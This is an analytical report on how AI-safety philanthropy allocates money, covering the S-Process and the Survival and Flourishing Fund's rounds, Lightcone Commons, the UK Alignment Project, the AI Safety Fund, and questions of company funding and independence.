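If A's 10 means the same as B's 10, averaging gives the better result, because the total value across both evaluators' curves is about 3% higher than under turn-taking. But if A doubled every number without changing any opinion, a plain average would cut Z's grant from $51,600 to $6,250, while turn-taking would leave every grant unchanged. The fund's equal weighting is meant to prevent this, but it assumes that each evaluator's numbers deserve the same total influence.

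Averaging does help a project that every evaluator ranks slightly below their favourites. Under turn-taking, such a project can get nothing, because each evaluator's money runs out before reaching it. In 2025 the Synthetic Mean Recommender recommended $676,000 for FAR AI, while the human Recommenders in all three tracks together recommended $243,000. The synthetic Recommender recommended nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the Freedom Track had backed heavily. This was probably partly because the institute already had $1.6 million by then, and an averaged curve also falls as a project receives money.

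### One supporter is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion, because the process generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about. The LTFF similarly approved a grant that one manager was enthusiastic about and several were neutral on, but a strongly negative score could still lead it to reject an application. In the S-Process, evaluators enter zero whether they think a project is useless or dangerous.

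This exposes the process to the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, and that person is often the one who is wrong. If six evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will.

Evaluators do better when they talk to each other. In 2021 some Recommenders at first wanted to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, and after discussion many of those organisations received nothing. The rules initially let any Recommender keep a grant off the public list without stopping the payment. The group unanimously gave up this right, because people would have assumed that Recommenders endorsed any grant they didn't keep off the list. The fund has since let Recommenders publicly disown a grant, which then carries an asterisk for each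 objector. The 2025 list has two asterisks beside a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio.

Zvi suggested letting evaluators enter negative numbers that everyone could see, and having the algorithm first fund projects that most evaluators would fund if they controlled the whole budget. He admitted that every mathematical fix he had come up with created terrible strategic incentives. For example, if negative numbers affected how money was allocated, evaluators would be tempted to give them to projects competing with their favourites.

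### Why applicants should ask for more

Under the default straight-line value curve, applicants could get larger grants by asking for more. Suppose an evaluator values a project's first dollar at 10 and can find other uses for money worth 5 per dollar. If the project could use at most $100,000, the line falls from 10 to zero over that range, and the grant is $50,000, the point where the line reaches 5. If the applicant convinces the evaluator that $1 million would be useful, the grant becomes $500,000. In general, if the first dollar is worth v, other uses are worth b per dollar, and the project can use at most L dollars, the grant is L × (1 − b/v), so doubling L doubles the grant.

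Zvi gave the example of a charity that could use $200,000 well and had no plans for more. An evaluator who entered $200,000 as the last useful dollar would end up giving it less. If the charity made up a use for more money, even just not having to raise funds next year, the evaluator could enter $400,000, and the charity would have a good chance of getting at least the $200,000 it needed.

Evaluators could correct for this with the concavity setting, by keeping the curve high up to the right amount and then dropping it steeply. Zvi thought this was a rather dishonest hack if one takes the inputs seriously, and that his colleagues' corrections came nowhere near removing the bias. Letting evaluators draw curves of any shape removes the arithmetic problem. For example, with a bar of 3, the research group that asked for $200,000 in slices worth 10, 4 and 1 per dollar gets $140,000 if its curve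 is a straight line to zero at $200,000, but $160,000 with its true curve. Evaluators may still anchor on the amount requested.

Zvi listed ten things that he thought would raise an applicant's grant, but stressed that they were not the ten things he would like applicants to do. One was to ask for lots of money. Another was to apply at all, since few did relative to the money available. He also advised applicants to make a credible case that they could spend what they asked for, and to have work that fit an established cause and an easily understood story of impact. He thought it helped to look competent and committed to the cause, and to know insiders, though not so closely that the insiders had to step aside. He also advised applicants to avoid obvious potential harms and awkward associations, and not to get caught lying.

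Most of this advice would work on any committee of busy people who know each other, but the advice about amounts is specific to the S-Process. It worried Zvi because it pushes organisations to grow beyond what they can do well. Conflicts of interest do a little less damage than elsewhere, since other evaluators can still fund the project. But Zvi had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, and believed this cost it a decent amount of money.

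In 2021 the Recommenders also had more money than they knew how to use, and any one of them, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. A project therefore only had to look better than "hold" to one person, which made the test nearly pass or fail. By 2026 Zvi would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more than the round contained. Projects now have to compete with each other, so it matters more that somebody is very excited about them. Exaggerating the amount needed still helps an applicant when the value curve is a straight line, but a higher bar makes all the grants smaller.

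### Funding orders and shared bills

Lightcone Commons asks for rankings instead of curves. Each evaluator enters a funding order, the order in which they would ideally give money away. For instance, they might fund project Alpha until further money there is only as good as money for Beta, then fund both until further money for either is only as good as money for Gamma. Funders can put projects, evaluators or both in their order. Dropping the numbers loses little, because turn-taking never compared one person's numbers with another's.

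The platform splits costs in proportion to budgets among funders who want the same project, among evaluators who want the same project, and among funders who want to defer to the same evaluator. Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, gives the example of one funder who wants a project to get up to $100,000 and another who wants it to get up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the keener funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If their budgets are equal, the less keen funder pays $50,000 in total and the keener one pays $100,000. If the less keen funder's budget is twice as large, they pay about $66,700 and $83,300.

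Proportional shares matter most when budgets are very unequal. Suppose a funder giving $10 million and another giving $1 million both rank a $100,000 project first. If they alternated, each would pay $50,000, which is 0.5% of one budget and 5% of the other. If they paid in proportion to their budgets, they would pay about $91,000 and $9,000, or about 0.9% of each budget.

The rule addresses donors' incentive to wait for others to give first, which the platform's website, *Lightcone Commons*, explains by comparison with investing. Investors want to be early because they get more equity per dollar. Donors want to be last because, if others fund the projects they all favour, they have more money left for the projects only they care about. The website describes the rule as imperfect but good enough.

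Before a round closes, each funder can change their budget or order, and the others can respond to every change. The round ends only when all funders approve their own grants. If funders kept cycling through the same changes, Habryka would arrange a compromise or remove a funder, though he thinks this very unlikely. After the round ends, funders have two months to pay, and those who don't can never take part again.

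There seems to be no published formal analysis of the S-Process, but there is related work on participatory budgeting, where a group decides together how to spend money. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Funding Public Goods via Best-Response Dynamics*, model people who each divide a sum of money among charities. In best-response dynamics, participants take turns rearranging their own contributions to get the outcome they prefer, given everyone else's contributions. The end of a Lightcone Commons round works rather like this, but the turn-taking algorithm differs because a simulated evaluator never takes back $1,000 once it is allocated, even if later gifts from others make it unnecessary.

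### Hiding interest in a project

That last feature can penalise honest evaluators. Suppose evaluators C and D have $100,000 each. D wants to give everything to project V. C values V at 10 − v/20, where v is the amount V has received in thousands of dollars, and values another project, W, at a constant 6.

If both are honest, each gives V $40,000, at which point C values V and W equally and switches to W. D keeps giving to V, which ends up with $140,000 to W's $60,000. By C's own curve, the last $40,000 V received was worth only 4 per dollar on average. If C had entered zero for V, D would still have given V $100,000, and the $40,000 C gave V would have gone to W at 6 per dollar. Hiding its interest in V therefore gains C 80,000 units of good. Splitting the cost of grants in proportion to budgets does not help, since equal budgets produce the same grants as taking turns.

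Hiding the value one sees in a grantee can also backfire. In the earlier example, if B had entered zero for Y in the hope that A would pay, A would have given Y only $10,000, and the result would have been about 5% worse by B's own curves.

Zvi found these temptations strong in 2021. Several Recommenders often wanted to fund the same organisation, and whoever ranked it first paid for it, which left the others more money for their remaining favourites. He decided to enter what he believed and thought everyone else did the same. Recommenders also had a reason not to game the process, because Tallinn could give less money to those who did and not invite them back.

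This is partly why Habryka values having the funder move last. He told Chen that funders should take some responsibility for checking whether anyone is avoiding a project because they expect others to pay for it. Zvi agrees that people can game the system a little, but thinks doing so would be obvious, which defeats the purpose.

This is convincing for crude cases, such as an evaluator who praises a project in a meeting and then enters zero. It is less convincing when someone lowers a 9 to a 7, because nobody knows the right number and the evaluator can claim to have had doubts. Honesty among the six people Tallinn chose probably depends more on whom he chose than on anyone's ability to catch cheating. On Lightcone Commons, funders can also hide their interest in a project, and no one above them can cut their budget if they do.

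## What happened when funders used the S-Process

Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Jaan Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The 2025 round is the easiest to study because the fund published how much each group of evaluators recommended for each organisation.

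### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its 2025 round to distribute between $10 million and $20 million, but the recommendations came to $34.33 million. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives estimates and totals for the eleven earlier rounds. Including 2025, nine of the twelve rounds exceeded the top of their estimated range, three of them only slightly, and none fell below the bottom. S-Process funders can see what extra money would buy, so a strong set of applications can lead them to increase the budget.

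About $9.7 million of the 2025 money was conditional. Under a matching pledge, which SFF introduced that year, Tallinn promises to add to what other donors give, at an agreed rate and up to a limit. At a rate of 0.5, an organisation must raise $200,000 elsewhere to collect $100,000. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted pledges, and it also counted the effect of the outside money. Counting that money makes sense if the pledge attracts donations that would not otherwise have come, but an organisation may be able to claim the match with gifts it would have received anyway. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advance grant covered $215,000 of the $1,607,000 recommendation, and a pledge covered the rest.

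The evaluators also directed very different sums:

| Track | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended | Average per Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6M–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | none | $3.58M | none |

On average, a Freedom Track evaluator directed almost eight times as much money as a Fairness Track evaluator. The gap presumably reflects how far Tallinn chose to defer to each of them. It has little to do with the subject of the applications, because Recommenders often funded work outside their own track. The Freedom Track recommended $14 million, but applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.8 million from all evaluators together, so at least $2.2 million of the track's money went to other work. The Survival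 and Flourishing Fund says that funding across tracks made the distinction between them less meaningful.

### How much depended on who judged

Some organisations owed nearly all their money to one track:

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS, which supports AI safety researchers from other fields | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
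| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |

Palisade was unusual in getting similar sums from the two larger tracks. Of the 88 entries on the fund's list, 33 got money from only one of the three human tracks and nine from all three.

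These gaps overstate how much the evaluators disagreed. The Fairness Track had so little money to give that its zeros are weak evidence of disagreement. The Main and Freedom Tracks directed almost the same amount, so a budget difference cannot explain the gaps between them, but the order of giving can. Suppose both tracks thought SecureDNA should get exactly $1.5 million, but the Main Track's evaluators ranked it first and the Freedom Track's evaluators ranked it behind several other projects. The Main Track would provide most of the money before the Freedom Track reached SecureDNA, and the table would show a large gap even though both groups agreed on the amount. SecureDNA's total was exactly $1.5 million, which is consistent with such a ceiling.

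MIRI's figures have another possible explanation. Its president, Nate Soares, was one of the six Main Track Recommenders and presumably had to recuse himself from decisions about it. If so, the evaluator most likely to favour MIRI could not support it, and the Main Track's $46,000 is only weak evidence that the other five thought poorly of its work. Still, conflicts and ordering seem unlikely to explain all the gaps in the table.

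### What another $5 million would have bought

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated a larger budget to produce its published list of further opportunities for other donors. For the first extra $5 million, the simulation used Tallinn's existing curves for the Recommenders. Those curves ended there, so it divided the next $10 million among the Recommenders in proportions based on the same curves. SFF listed only additional amounts that were at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the organisation had asked for.

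| Organisation | Recommended in the round | Additional with $5M more | Additional with $15M more |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Not on the list | $360,000 | $510,000 |

This shows donors which organisations the evaluators thought could use more money. With the larger budget, METR's total would have more than tripled, while MIRI's would have risen by only a tenth. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was not among the published grants but would have received 7% of the next $5 million, which puts it just below the funding bar. An ordinary list of grants doesn't show such near misses, which may be the best places for a small donor to start looking.

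But the table doesn't show where the next $50,000 should go, because it gives totals only at $5 million and $15 million. Several donors could fill the same gap without knowing about each other. The simulation also uses Tallinn's trust in the evaluators, so a donor who preferred the Fairness Track's judgement would need a different list. The $15 million column is probably less reliable, because it depends on parts of the curves that the Recommenders had little reason to draw carefully.

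### Speculation Grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for a project about to run out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) therefore gives budgets to individuals called Speculators, who can each approve a grant without waiting for the round. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, there are about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. All the money comes from Tallinn. Speculators can approve a grant within a week, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

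The early grant counts towards the amount the later round recommends. If a project gets $50,000 early and the round recommends $120,000, the fund pays another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the project keeps its $50,000.

The round also determines how much the Speculator can give in future. SFF calls this arrangement an "impact future", because the grant's effect on the Speculator's budget depends on a later judgement. In the fund's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. The Recommenders' curves later imply that this grant was as valuable as $33,000 would be if every dollar did as much good as the round's best one. Tallinn has set aside enough to reward such value at three to one, so Alice's budget grows by $99,000, to $249,000, though she never receives any of this money herself.

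A Speculator's budget changes by g × (kv − 1), where g is the size of the grant, v is its average value per dollar as a fraction of the value of the round's best dollar, and k is the reward rate. At a rate of three, Alice breaks even if her grant's average dollar is a third as good as the round's best dollar. The rate is Tallinn's chosen reward pot divided by the total value of all the Speculators' grants, so Speculators compete with each other. If that total had been twice as high and the pot the same, the rate would have been 1.5. Alice would have got back $49,500 and ended up slightly worse off, although her grant was just as good.

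This rewards people for predicting what the Recommenders will think, which may differ from what is true. A Speculator who funds a good but unusual project early will lose budget if the Recommenders don't see its merit by the end of the round. SFF reduces one conflict of interest by removing a Speculator's own curves from the calculation if that person is also a Recommender. Speculators can also fund projects that the round is unlikely to value, at the expense of their future budgets.

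In the 2025 round, seven organisations on the list had received more from Speculators than the round later recommended. For example, the Center for AI Safety had received $433,911 and the round recommended $289,000. The excess totalled $590,000, which is small compared with the $6.15 million of recommended money that Speculators had already paid out. But that total excludes the worst misses, the projects that got an early grant and then nothing from the round. There were probably around 30 of these, because the round considered about 120 proposals, nearly all of which would have had a Speculation Grant, and the list has only 88 entries.

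Speculators also control entry to the round. An application needs a Speculation Grant to be guaranteed consideration, although a Recommender can add an application directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Seven of the organisations on the 2025 list had an early grant of exactly $10,000, which seems meant more to get them into the round than to meet an urgent need. One of them, The Future Society, later got a recommendation of $336,000. A project unknown to all 40 Speculators could be excluded before any Recommender saw it.

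### The 2026 round under strain

Two of the 2026 evaluators publicised the round to large audiences. Liron Shapira, a Main Track Recommender who hosts the programme Doom Debates, urged people to apply "ASAP". In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), he explained that Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as liability laws and an off switch, and more constructive work, such as safety controls built into hardware. Scott Alexander invited applications in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. The round received about 200 proposals, about 80 more than the year before.

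In July, with the round still under way, Main Track Recommender Zach Stein-Perlman published *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). Stein-Perlman liked the basic idea of the S-Process but thought SFF's version was bad. The compulsory tasks alone took much longer than the suggested 30 hours. One task was to look at the top of each of 200 applications and score it from 0 to 4 for interest, all within an hour, which allows 18 seconds per application. Applications were so long that Stein-Perlman probably read none in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

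More seriously, some value curves did not match the beliefs of the Recommenders who entered them, and because the algorithm uses the curves to choose grants, errors in them lead to the wrong grants. An experienced Recommender had entered curves implying that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed them after Stein-Perlman objected. A Recommender, possibly the same one, thought the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the whole post. The problem was worse for matching pledges, because the organisers explained the details only at the end and some evaluators probably left the settings at their defaults.

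Stein-Perlman also complained that most Recommenders were new to the job and that nobody followed an applicant from one year to the next. Applicants waited five months for a decision. Stein-Perlman still guessed that SFF's grants achieved "probably over half" of what a better system would achieve with the same budget, and thought the fund did substantially more good than harm. The guess rested mainly on past rounds because Tallinn had not yet chosen the 2026 grants.

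The organiser who runs the company behind the process replied with several corrections. Recommenders had to skim all 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide the proposals among themselves. The bug that stopped people from finishing the scoring task affected three proposals, and the team fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The edit log showed that the software had reverted one of Stein-Perlman's notes and cut short three others. The question about why an applicant needs money quickly was optional. Speculators had also approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, so many projects had not waited five months. The organiser defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications, which would compete with the serious ones for attention.

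These corrections make the software sound less broken, but they do not answer the complaint about time. An evaluator who spent one hour skimming and the other 29 on 50 proposals would have about 35 minutes for each, before any meetings. The problem was not new. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) reported having had no way to investigate every promising applicant seriously in 2024 or 2025, even with extra hours. The reply also did not address the charge that the curves misstated evaluators' views, which is probably the most damaging one for a process that depends on them.

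Zvi considered Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid but remained positive overall. The 2026 round had better tools, more money and much better projects to fund than earlier rounds. Its main problem was that nobody could keep 200 applications in mind, and the rules required evaluators to return to all of them several times, with little benefit. Zvi also found it hard to reduce many conflicting considerations to a single number, the marginal value of a dollar, and saw no fix that would not complicate the process further.

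SFF planned to announce the main recommendations in September and those of its three themed rounds by the end of November, but it does not appear to have announced any by early December.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons removes many of the rules that Stein-Perlman and Zvi complained about. Evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, and the form has only four required sections. Matching pledges get no special treatment, and evaluators judge for themselves whether a match will bring in new money. Rounds are planned every three months, and Habryka hopes to make them monthly in 2027.

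Some of these freedoms disadvantage unknown applicants. SFF has at least one evaluator investigate each application, whereas evaluators on Lightcone Commons can ignore anything outside their interests, as Zvi planned to do. Lightcone's staff read every application first and give it several ratings from one to five stars, which evaluators can see. A commenter asked whether these ratings would influence funding. They easily could if evaluators use them to choose which of thousands of applications to open, and a platform that wants to be neutral should take that risk seriously.

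Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder. Funders first have a call with Habryka, who wants to know that they will protect applicants' information and have a substantial chance of giving $50,000 or more in the coming round. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka estimates that the process could take two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who needs to find one, and about fifty for one who wants to choose projects directly.

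Lightcone charges funders a 2% evaluator fee and a 3% platform fee on top of their grants, with lower rates for those who give a lot. At full rates, a $20 million round that relied entirely on evaluators would pay them $400,000 and Lightcone $600,000. An evaluator who directed $5 million would earn $100,000 for perhaps 60 to 80 hours of work, if they did only the minimum. This could attract able people who would otherwise be too busy. However, it also rewards evaluators for winning funders' confidence and recommending spending, and they earn nothing for persuading a funder to keep the money. SFF's Speculators, by contrast, can win only a larger budget to give away.

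Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. Lightcone may refuse to handle a payment through its own legal entities, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. This protects unpopular projects, but a funder who thinks another funder's grant is dangerous can only try to persuade them not to make it.

Funders can appoint direct grantors, who make urgent grants on their own authority between rounds. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors who choose well and to repay part of any grant that came close to being funded in the round. This resembles SFF's system of impact futures, except that each funder decides the reward and no formula compares the grantors.

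Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other funders gave $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $3 million and $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund expected to give about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 between them. Excluding Tallinn's, these tentative offers totaled $14.3 million, or $9.3 million without Moskovitz's, so meeting Tallinn's condition probably depended on Moskovitz, the field's other large donor. The two men would have supplied about 60% of the money.

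The evaluators differed even less from those in earlier rounds. Habryka chooses them personally, unless a funder brings their own. Four of the first seven he named are also on SFF's list of Speculators: Habryka himself, Zvi, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another, Caleb Parikh, runs the ARM Fund and chaired the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka's own organisation also depends on grants, and SFF recommended $1,311,000 for it in 2025. The platform gives new donors access to experienced judges, who are largely the same people who already guided much of the field's money.

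Habryka aimed to announce the first grants by about 23 October. Lightcone Commons has since announced on its website that the first round is complete, with a report on what it funded. The second round should finish in January 2027. The platform now also takes applications for other funds, starting with an Epistemics Fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought. Projects that apply through the Epistemics Fund also enter the standard round, so one application can reach both sets of funders.

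## Calls for proposals funded jointly by governments, companies and foundations

Governments, companies and foundations usually pool money through a single call for proposals. Each contributes a sum, one organisation runs the call, and expert reviewers judge the applications against published criteria. A government department has to show that it treated applicants fairly, and a foundation or company has to satisfy its own board, so they can't let trusted individuals direct their money as freely as Jaan Tallinn can with his own. The main example for catastrophic AI risk is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute runs.

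### The Alignment Project

The institute opened the call on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and several private funds. Researchers could ask for £50,000 to £1 million, and sometimes more.

The first application form was short, with 500 words on the problem, 500 on outputs and timetable, and 200 on the budget. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria:

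- The work is relevant to the institute's research priorities.
- The plan is feasible in the time and with the money requested.
- The approach is original.
- The results will be concrete enough for companies, regulators or other researchers to use.
- The team and its budget are likely to deliver.

| Stage | What applicants sent | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 1,200 words | Institute researchers, called Research Sponsors | 101 of more than 800 shortlisted |
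| Second | Full proposal and itemised budget | Independent expert panel, then a selection board | 60 of the 101 funded |

About one in 13 applications to the AI Security Institute's call for alignment research succeeded, compared with one in five at the Long-Term Future Fund. The applicants came from 466 institutions, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Most applications were rejected on the short form, and the institute had allowed only a week to review those forms.

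Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a Research Sponsor. The AI Security Institute gave the sponsor no vote on the final decision, to avoid "advocacy bias" (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, gave the lead evaluator the most influential voice. Excluding the sponsor protects against favouritism, but it also denies a vote to the person who has just spent a month learning whether the team can do the work.

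A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so one enthusiastic reviewer could not get a project funded if the others thought it infeasible. That suits a government, which must be able to defend each grant, but the call probably misses some of the unusual projects that the S-Process would fund. The criteria did not include risk reduced per pound. The institute told applicants that asking for more money would not hurt their chances if they could justify the budget, so the process took little account of marginal value.

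The 60 projects include technical and economic research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them in readable language. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

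### Where the £27 million came from

The institute had more good proposals than it could fund. In November 2025 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving (2025), wrote on social media that about 100 applications were very promising and that the funding gap was £13 million to £17 million. By February 2026 OpenAI and other new backers had helped to raise another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was almost half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. It would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant of £450,000.

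The new money almost closed the gap, yet 41 shortlisted proposals were not funded, so lack of money probably doesn't explain all the rejections. The final panel may have rejected some proposals for quality, or the budgets may have grown during the month of revisions.

The backers of the £27 million shared one application process, but at least some of them kept control of what their money could fund. The Canadian contribution of up to $1 million was only for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the research institute that handled it. It went to four Canadian projects, which each get $165,000 for one year and may get a second year of funding (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs $660,000, so the $1 million could not pay for a second year of all four at the same rate.

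The terms also depend on the funder. The British government's grant agreement is standard and non-negotiable, but other funders may set their own terms, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Companies may receive investment in return for shares instead of a grant. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on progress, and doesn't allow grant money to be spent on lobbying. Payment in arrears may be hard for a two-person non-profit, which is less able than a university to cover a month's salaries, but the institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

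Decisions were due by 19 November 2025, but the institute announced the grants in February 2026, five months after the first deadline, though some winners may have heard earlier. Astralis Foundation promised final decisions within eight weeks for its joint call with Macroscopic Ventures, which is easier when both funders are private.

### The second round that did not come

In February, the AI Security Institute said that a second round would open in the summer, as did the UK government in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants.

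The institute doesn't give a reason there, but it lost several of the people who had run the call. Irving left for family reasons, he writes in *Reflections on AISI*, and founded a non-profit research organisation, Resolution, with two colleagues from the institute's alignment team and researchers from the safety group Timaeus. Coefficient Giving has since given Resolution $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project's 16 listed backers had raised for 60 projects, which was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution.

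The institute may still make grants on this scale again. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million for testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Together, the companies and their partners provided more than $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund.

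In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund, announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports this and lists 11 new recipients. They had received more than $5 million in total, so the closure doesn't seem to have ended their grants. Their proposals were chosen from over 100 submitted to calls the fund issued in late 2024. Among the recipients, Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the non-profit SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

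The fund's oversight changed more than its grants did. The Forum, an association founded by the companies, now decides how to spend the remaining money, which goes to narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research. In its announcement, the Forum described the review of those proposals as rigorous but didn't say who the reviewers were, what criteria they used or how they handled conflicts of interest. It didn't name a new outside administrator either. About 18 months after the philanthropic donors gave to the fund, it no longer had an independent manager.

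### Company money and independence

A company that pays for research into the dangers of its own products could influence the results by steering the choice of topics, rejecting awkward projects, or restricting publication. Even if it did none of these, researchers hoping for another grant might avoid upsetting it.

According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its grant did not influence the Alignment Project's selection process and only allowed the institute to fund more projects that it had already vetted. The dates support this, since Irving's team had reviewed all the applications by November and was still looking for money. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy also helps administer the grant, which probably puts some distance between the company and the researchers.

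OpenAI's assurance covers only its own money, though. The institute's rules let every funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon had been backers from the start. The institute does not appear to have published whether either of them did so. It also told applicants that limits on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that they should check before releasing results, which is a weak assurance for researchers whose findings embarrass a backer.

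Some of the seven advisers who guide the project's direction have ties to companies or grant recipients. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. These ties don't show that anyone acted improperly. The institute says it considered conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and an adviser on research priorities need not see individual applications. But it doesn't seem to have named the members of the panel or the board, so outsiders cannot check who stepped aside from which decision.

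OpenAI defends the arrangement by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research. If the companies' current methods fail, the field will need ideas that don't share the same weaknesses. Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, agrees that such ideas are needed. He thinks safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. This is a good argument for independent research, but it supports company funding only if the research stays independent when companies pay for it.

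Critics would rather keep the money separate. An article that the Federation of American Scientists published with *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recommends that American federally funded research centres assess frontier models, because the agreements that govern them restrict outside work. The centres therefore don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The AI Security Institute doesn't fully meet that standard, because it tests the leading companies' models and one of those companies paid for a fifth of its grant programme. The money funded outside researchers, not the tests, but a public body that wants a similar contribution next time has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

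How much company funding matters depends on the research. A Yale economist's theorem about incentives won't reduce any company's sales. Companies might be less happy with Van Roy's model of how training goes wrong, but it was still funded, which is mild evidence that their involvement didn't keep awkward subjects out. SecureBio's tests for the AI Safety Fund are more sensitive, because a bad result could delay a product or invite regulation. Yet the AI Safety Fund has the weaker safeguards of the two funds, since the companies' own association runs it and no government backs it.

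Donating a product instead of cash creates another kind of dependence, because researchers who build their work around the product may find it hard to continue without the company. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service, for safety research on models that anyone can download. The British government's new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity, but they are still valuable to the many researchers who could not otherwise afford to run large experiments.

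Resolution's founders decided against joining an AI company, partly because "we might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to making superintelligent AI safe, they think it will be easier to say so loudly from outside a company. They would still work with companies on particular projects.

### Humanity AI

Foundations can avoid the problem by pooling money without the companies. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI and committed $500 million to it over five years, which makes it far larger than either of the calls above. Its members include the MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Packard foundations, and Packard also supported the AI Safety Fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled money.

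The most detailed account of Humanity AI's first grants comes from Cummings (2026), in *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, on a commercial site for grant applicants. Cummings says the founders presented the fund as a counterweight to the influence of AI developers, and thinks the pooled structure is faster because ten boards don't have to approve every grant. In May 2026 the foundations announced about $18 million. Ten organisations on Cummings's list got $500,000 each, and a project to hold public discussions about AI through American libraries got $3 million. The other $10 million was for the open call. The total is under 4% of the $500 million commitment, so the foundations will have to give much faster to spend it all by 2030.

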